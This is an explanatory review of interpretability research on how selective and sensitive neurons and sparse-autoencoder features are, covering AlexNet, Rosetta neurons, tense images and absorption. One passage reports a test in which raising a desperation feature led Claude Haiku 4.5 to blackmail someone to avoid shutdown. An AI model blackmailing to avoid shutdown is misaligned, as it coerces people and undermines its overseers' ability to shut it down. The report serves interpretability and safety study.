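Whether a neuron looks selective can depend on the measure used. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures on 5,210 neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, using the 721,536 training photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. One neuron appeared to detect Monarch butterflies, which are in 1,241 of these photographs.

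| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest photographs that show Monarchs | 98% |
| Difference between the mean activations, scaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarch photographs that are among the 60 strongest | 5% |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of photographs above that threshold that show something else | Over 99% |

The first row gives selectivity among the top examples, and the third gives sensitivity at the same cutoff. Monarch photographs appeared at every level of the neuron's activation, and 72 did not activate it at all.

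The second row compares averages:

(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

where μ_A is the neuron's mean activation on Monarchs and μ_B its mean on everything else. Means of 40 and 2 give a score of 0.90. But there are about 720,000 other photographs, so a mean of 2 would still allow 36,000 of them to reach 40 while the rest stay at zero.

Informedness is the share of Monarchs above a threshold, plus the share of other photographs below it, minus 1. It gives the two groups equal weight, although Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a threshold excluded 90% of the other photographs, about 72,000 of them would still be above it, far more than the total number of Monarchs. A feature can therefore have high informedness and very low selectivity in the dataset.

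Gale and colleagues found no hidden neuron in AlexNet that activated more on every member of one class than on everything else. In the neuron that came closest, only 8% of Monarch photographs produced more activation than every photograph of something else. Yet 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they examined in the last hidden layer scored above 0.9 on the comparison of means. They found a similar disagreement between the measures in two later networks, for neurons an earlier study had identified as bus detectors.

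They also used an image generator to optimize 100 images for each of several thousand neurons and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for 59% of the output neurons, which each have an assigned class, but for only 3 to 4% of neurons in the two hidden layers tested. When people agreed on an object for a hidden neuron, that object matched the class of the photograph that activated the neuron most in only 23 to 34% of cases. One neuron's generated images looked like dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

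Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their evidence supports this for whole objects but shows less about selectivity in general, because they measured selectivity against the classifier's own categories and told participants to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A neuron perfectly selective for an orange and black pattern would have done badly on both tests. They suspect that the Monarch neuron responds to some unidentified property that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

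A neuron that no single description fits may respond to several distinct things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. For each of the image regions that activate a neuron most, the method multiplies every incoming weight by the activation that passes through it, which gives the exact contribution of each neuron in the previous layer. It then groups regions with similar contributions and splits the neuron into one part per group. A weight that matters mainly for oceans goes to the ocean part, and weights that don't clearly belong to one part are divided among them. Because the parts' weights add up to the original weights, the parts together reproduce the neuron's weighted sum exactly.

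One could then measure the selectivity of each part separately. But the groups come only from the strongest regions, and Bağcı and colleagues note that including more regions may add more concepts. A response that appears only at moderate activations could still be missing from the groups.

### Neurons that recur across models

Most of these results come from small or old networks, and larger ones might have cleaner neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, find that some do. They ran pairs of independently trained models on the same inputs and looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons in the two models that are each other's closest match by activation correlation. The language models had up to 30 billion parameters and the image models up to 5 billion.

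Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, in proportion to that total raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by 60%. By Dravid and colleagues' measures, Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, while other neurons did not.

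They explain this as competition for limited space. If the things worth representing have ranks r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with importance proportional to r^−β, the best allocation in their model is

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 otherwise

where s(r) measures how cleanly a single neuron represents the thing with rank r, and r₀ is a cutoff that rises with the size of the network. Let β be 2 and r₀ be 10. The thing ranked 5th gets a score of 3, and the one ranked 15th gets zero, which means that it stays mixed with others. Raising r₀ to 20 takes roughly four times as many neurons. The scores then become 15 and 0.8, so the first neuron is much cleaner and the second thing has begun to separate. Most of the long tail remains mixed.

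The measurements supporting this theory are indirect. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how far a neuron's effect on the output concentrates on a few tokens, which describes what the neuron promotes rather than what activates it. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 most activating images for each neuron and asked whether these shared a single visual feature. This has the same weakness as any reading of top examples, so a neuron with the sailing latent's profile would pass. Dravid and colleagues say that their measures are suitable for comparing groups of neurons, and the rising trend is probably real, but neither measure gives the selectivity of an individual neuron.

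One further experiment used a Rosetta neuron, which has counterparts in other models, to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages. The neuron, from Pythia-6.9B, responds to JavaScript, and the functions were ranked by how strongly they activated it. The top-ranked functions, up to a total of 16 million tokens (the size of the JavaScript portion), matched the real JavaScript functions with an F1 of 0.98, so within this collection the neuron was both highly selective and highly sensitive. Another neuron that responds to JavaScript, but has no counterpart in other models, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from picking functions at random. It seemed to respond to web programming more broadly.

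This is unusually strong evidence that a single neuron can be a good detector, because the test covers a whole dataset and uses labels made for another purpose. However, Dravid and colleagues chose the neuron for its response to JavaScript, so it does not represent Rosetta neurons in general. The dataset also contained only code, and the neuron might respond to other things in ordinary prose.

### Why lookalikes leave a feature inactive

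A feature for bananas should not activate on the yellow, curved bill of a duck. An ordinary sample may contain few duck bills, so the feature could have high measured selectivity without being tested on the inputs most likely to activate it wrongly. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies how networks keep features inactive on such lookalikes.

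Their method uses gradient times input, but applies it to the neurons of an earlier layer instead of to pixels or tokens. Each earlier neuron i receives the score

S_i = h_i · ∂f/∂h_i

where h_i is its activation and f is the feature's value before the ReLU. The positive scores add up to the total excitation E⁺, and the negative ones to the total inhibition E⁻. If the scores account for the whole activation, f is approximately E⁺ − E⁻. Hamblin and colleagues checked this on 20 class outputs and found a correlation close to 1 when they used most layers of the network, though it was much worse when they used pixels.

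Suppose a picture of a duck excites a banana feature by 12, through the colour and curve of the bill, and inhibits it by 13, through the nearby eye and feathers. The total is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. A picture of a plain grey wall, which neither excites nor inhibits the feature, also gives zero. The activation alone doesn't distinguish the two pictures, but without inhibition the duck would have reached 12. Hamblin and colleagues call inputs with large amounts of both excitation and inhibition "maximally tense images".

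The inputs with the lowest values before the ReLU are a less useful alternative. The ReLU outputs zero for both −1 and −100, so training does little to favour large negative values. In the first layer of Inception V1, the most inhibiting images look like the most exciting ones with their colours reversed. In later layers the two sets seem unrelated, and people could not learn to predict one from the other.

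Hamblin and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to curves at a certain angle. In some tense images, a curve in one place excited the neuron while a curve in another place inhibited it. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different neurons, so a map of important regions could not separate them. For these images, they used gradient ascent to make one image that exaggerates the exciting contributions and another that exaggerates the inhibiting ones.

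Tense images are also promising starting points for a search. If covering the duck's eye activates the banana feature, the eye was inhibiting it, and the edited picture is a new activating input that would not have been found by looking at top examples. The edit is necessary because tension can also arise when accidental overlap between directions gives an unrelated input some excitation that the network has to cancel.

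Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each output received contributions only from its own input. With 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons, changing one number also sent excitation and inhibition to the outputs for the other numbers. A tense image may therefore resemble what the feature responds to, or it may only activate some of the same neurons.

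### Similar top examples, different effects

Two features can also respond to nearly the same inputs but do different things in the model. Anthropic's informal notes for May 2026 compare two features that were active on the word "green" in a question about the colour of grass. Both features had top examples about green in computer code, and both made words for green more likely. Suppressing one while the model answered changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

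Their connections to features in later layers explained the difference. The feature with no effect on the answer mainly fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing this feature changed the response from the correct 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

To see whether such connections help in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. The score is

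(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples alone were hardly better than chance. This is partly because the researchers chose features with similar examples, and ten groups are a small sample. Still, it means that even a correct description of what activates a feature can fail to explain what the feature does in the model. Likewise, a candidate input from a search shows that the feature is active on that input, but one has to change the feature and run the model again to learn whether the activation affects the output.

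This matters most when the behaviour is serious. In another test, the researchers compared features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which it normally refuses to do. Raising one feature led it to blackmail, while raising others with similar top examples had no effect. The effective feature was connected to later features that seemed to be about acting out of desperation, while the others were connected to features that seemed to be about discussing it.

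### How often features miss matching text

All these measures start from inputs that activate a feature or nearly do. Sensitivity concerns inputs that match the feature's concept but don't activate it. Anthropic's notes for July 2024 describe an attempt to measure sensitivity for the well-known features in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 excerpts of 128 tokens for relevance on a scale from 0 to 10. They then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the highly rated excerpts. They could not test the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the bridge came up too rarely.

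The other three latents were inactive on most of the relevant excerpts. The brain sciences latent did not respond to a passage, rated 10 for relevance, about how nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue. The tourist attractions latent was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat. Other latents responded to more of the excerpts, but the most sensitive one for brain sciences seemed to be about methods in studies of people instead. One latent for the history of tourist attractions was active on every excerpt rated 9 or above.

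The researchers found that several latents sometimes divide a topic between them. For example, a second brain latent was active near the word "brain" in contexts where the first was often inactive. They could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way. Their descriptions may also have been too broad. The latent they called "brain sciences" may respond only to one way of writing about the subject.

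The method of Tian and colleagues avoids this problem because it generates new texts from 15 examples that activate the latent, without using a description of it. Ten are top examples, and the other five are sampled with a preference for stronger activations. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often vague.

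The main analysis used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that were easy to interpret from their examples (an automatic score of at least 0.9), 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24), so a clear theme in a latent's examples is a poor guide to how much of that theme the latent covers.

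The blind human check makes bad writing an unlikely explanation for the failures. For the interpretable latents it covered, raters called 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real ones, and called only one failed text unrelated. For some latents, the new texts may have failed because they had too little text before the trigger. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the intended trigger, and these failed more often. Three of the eight interpretable latents with a sensitivity of zero may have failed because their texts began with the trigger.

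Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The trend remained when Tian and colleagues corrected for how often the latents were active, and it appeared in smaller SAEs of seven types. At a fixed width, SAEs that used more latents per token had somewhat higher sensitivity.

These averages leave out many latents. To be included, a latent had to have at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens and activate reliably on shortened examples. The share excluded grew steadily with width.

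| Latents in the SAE | Latents considered | Latents kept | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 79% |

The second requirement raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98 across 112 smaller SAEs, a bigger change than the difference between the narrowest and widest SAEs in the table. Some of the excluded latents may be unreliable, but others may be perfectly sensitive when given the long contexts they need. Average sensitivity still fell as SAEs got wider at every cutoff that Tian and colleagues tried, but the averages apply only to common latents that work on short texts.

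The method also counts any activation above zero as a success. A latent that reached 40 on its top examples and 1 on every new text would have a sensitivity of 100%. Recording the activation ratio for each new text would distinguish this latent from one that activates strongly on all of them.

### Absorption

Absorption, in which a narrower latent is active in place of a broader one, is one known cause of low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues give the example of a latent for mathematics that is inactive on algebra because the SAE also has a latent for algebra. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists absorption among the standard things to measure in an SAE.

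This follows from training an SAE to use few latents. Suppose the internal state is (1, 0) for mathematics in general and (1, 1) for algebra, where the second number is specific to algebra. An SAE could have a mathematics latent that adds (1, 0) and an algebra latent that adds (0, 1), but rebuilding the algebra state would then take both latents. If the algebra latent adds (1, 1) instead, the SAE can rebuild that state with the algebra latent alone.

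The mathematics latent must then be inactive on algebra. An encoder row of (1, −1) does this because its dot product is 1 with the general state and 0 with the algebra state. The negative weight suppresses the latent on algebra, much as the banana feature is suppressed on duck bills, except that algebra is a real instance of mathematics.

If the latent activates on all mathematical texts except those about algebra, and 30 of 100 mathematical texts are about algebra, its sensitivity for mathematics is 70%, even if its selectivity is 100%. A reader who sees geometry, statistics and calculus in the top examples will probably not notice that algebra is missing. A search for high activations would not reveal the gap either, because it moves away from texts that leave the latent inactive. Finding the gap requires testing the latent on new texts that fit the description, chosen without regard to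 whether they activate it.

Absorption could help explain why wider SAEs have lower sensitivity, since they have room for more narrow latents. Similarly, the Arabic latent studied by Bricken and colleagues was inactive on five examples of the prefix meaning "the", and a different Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. But Tian and colleagues did not test how many of the failures they found come from absorption, and one of their results gives some reason for doubt. A narrow latent that takes over from a broad one should have a similar decoder vector, so latents with a close neighbour should tend to have low sensitivity. Instead, latents with closer neighbours had slightly higher sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.06.

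A direct test would be to take the texts that failed to activate a latent, list the other latents that were active at the expected token, and check whether any had a narrower meaning and a decoder vector pointing partly in the same direction as the original latent's. If most failures had such a substitute, the SAE would still represent the concept, but under several latents. If few did, the original latent would be failing to activate on text that no other latent in the SAE accounts for.
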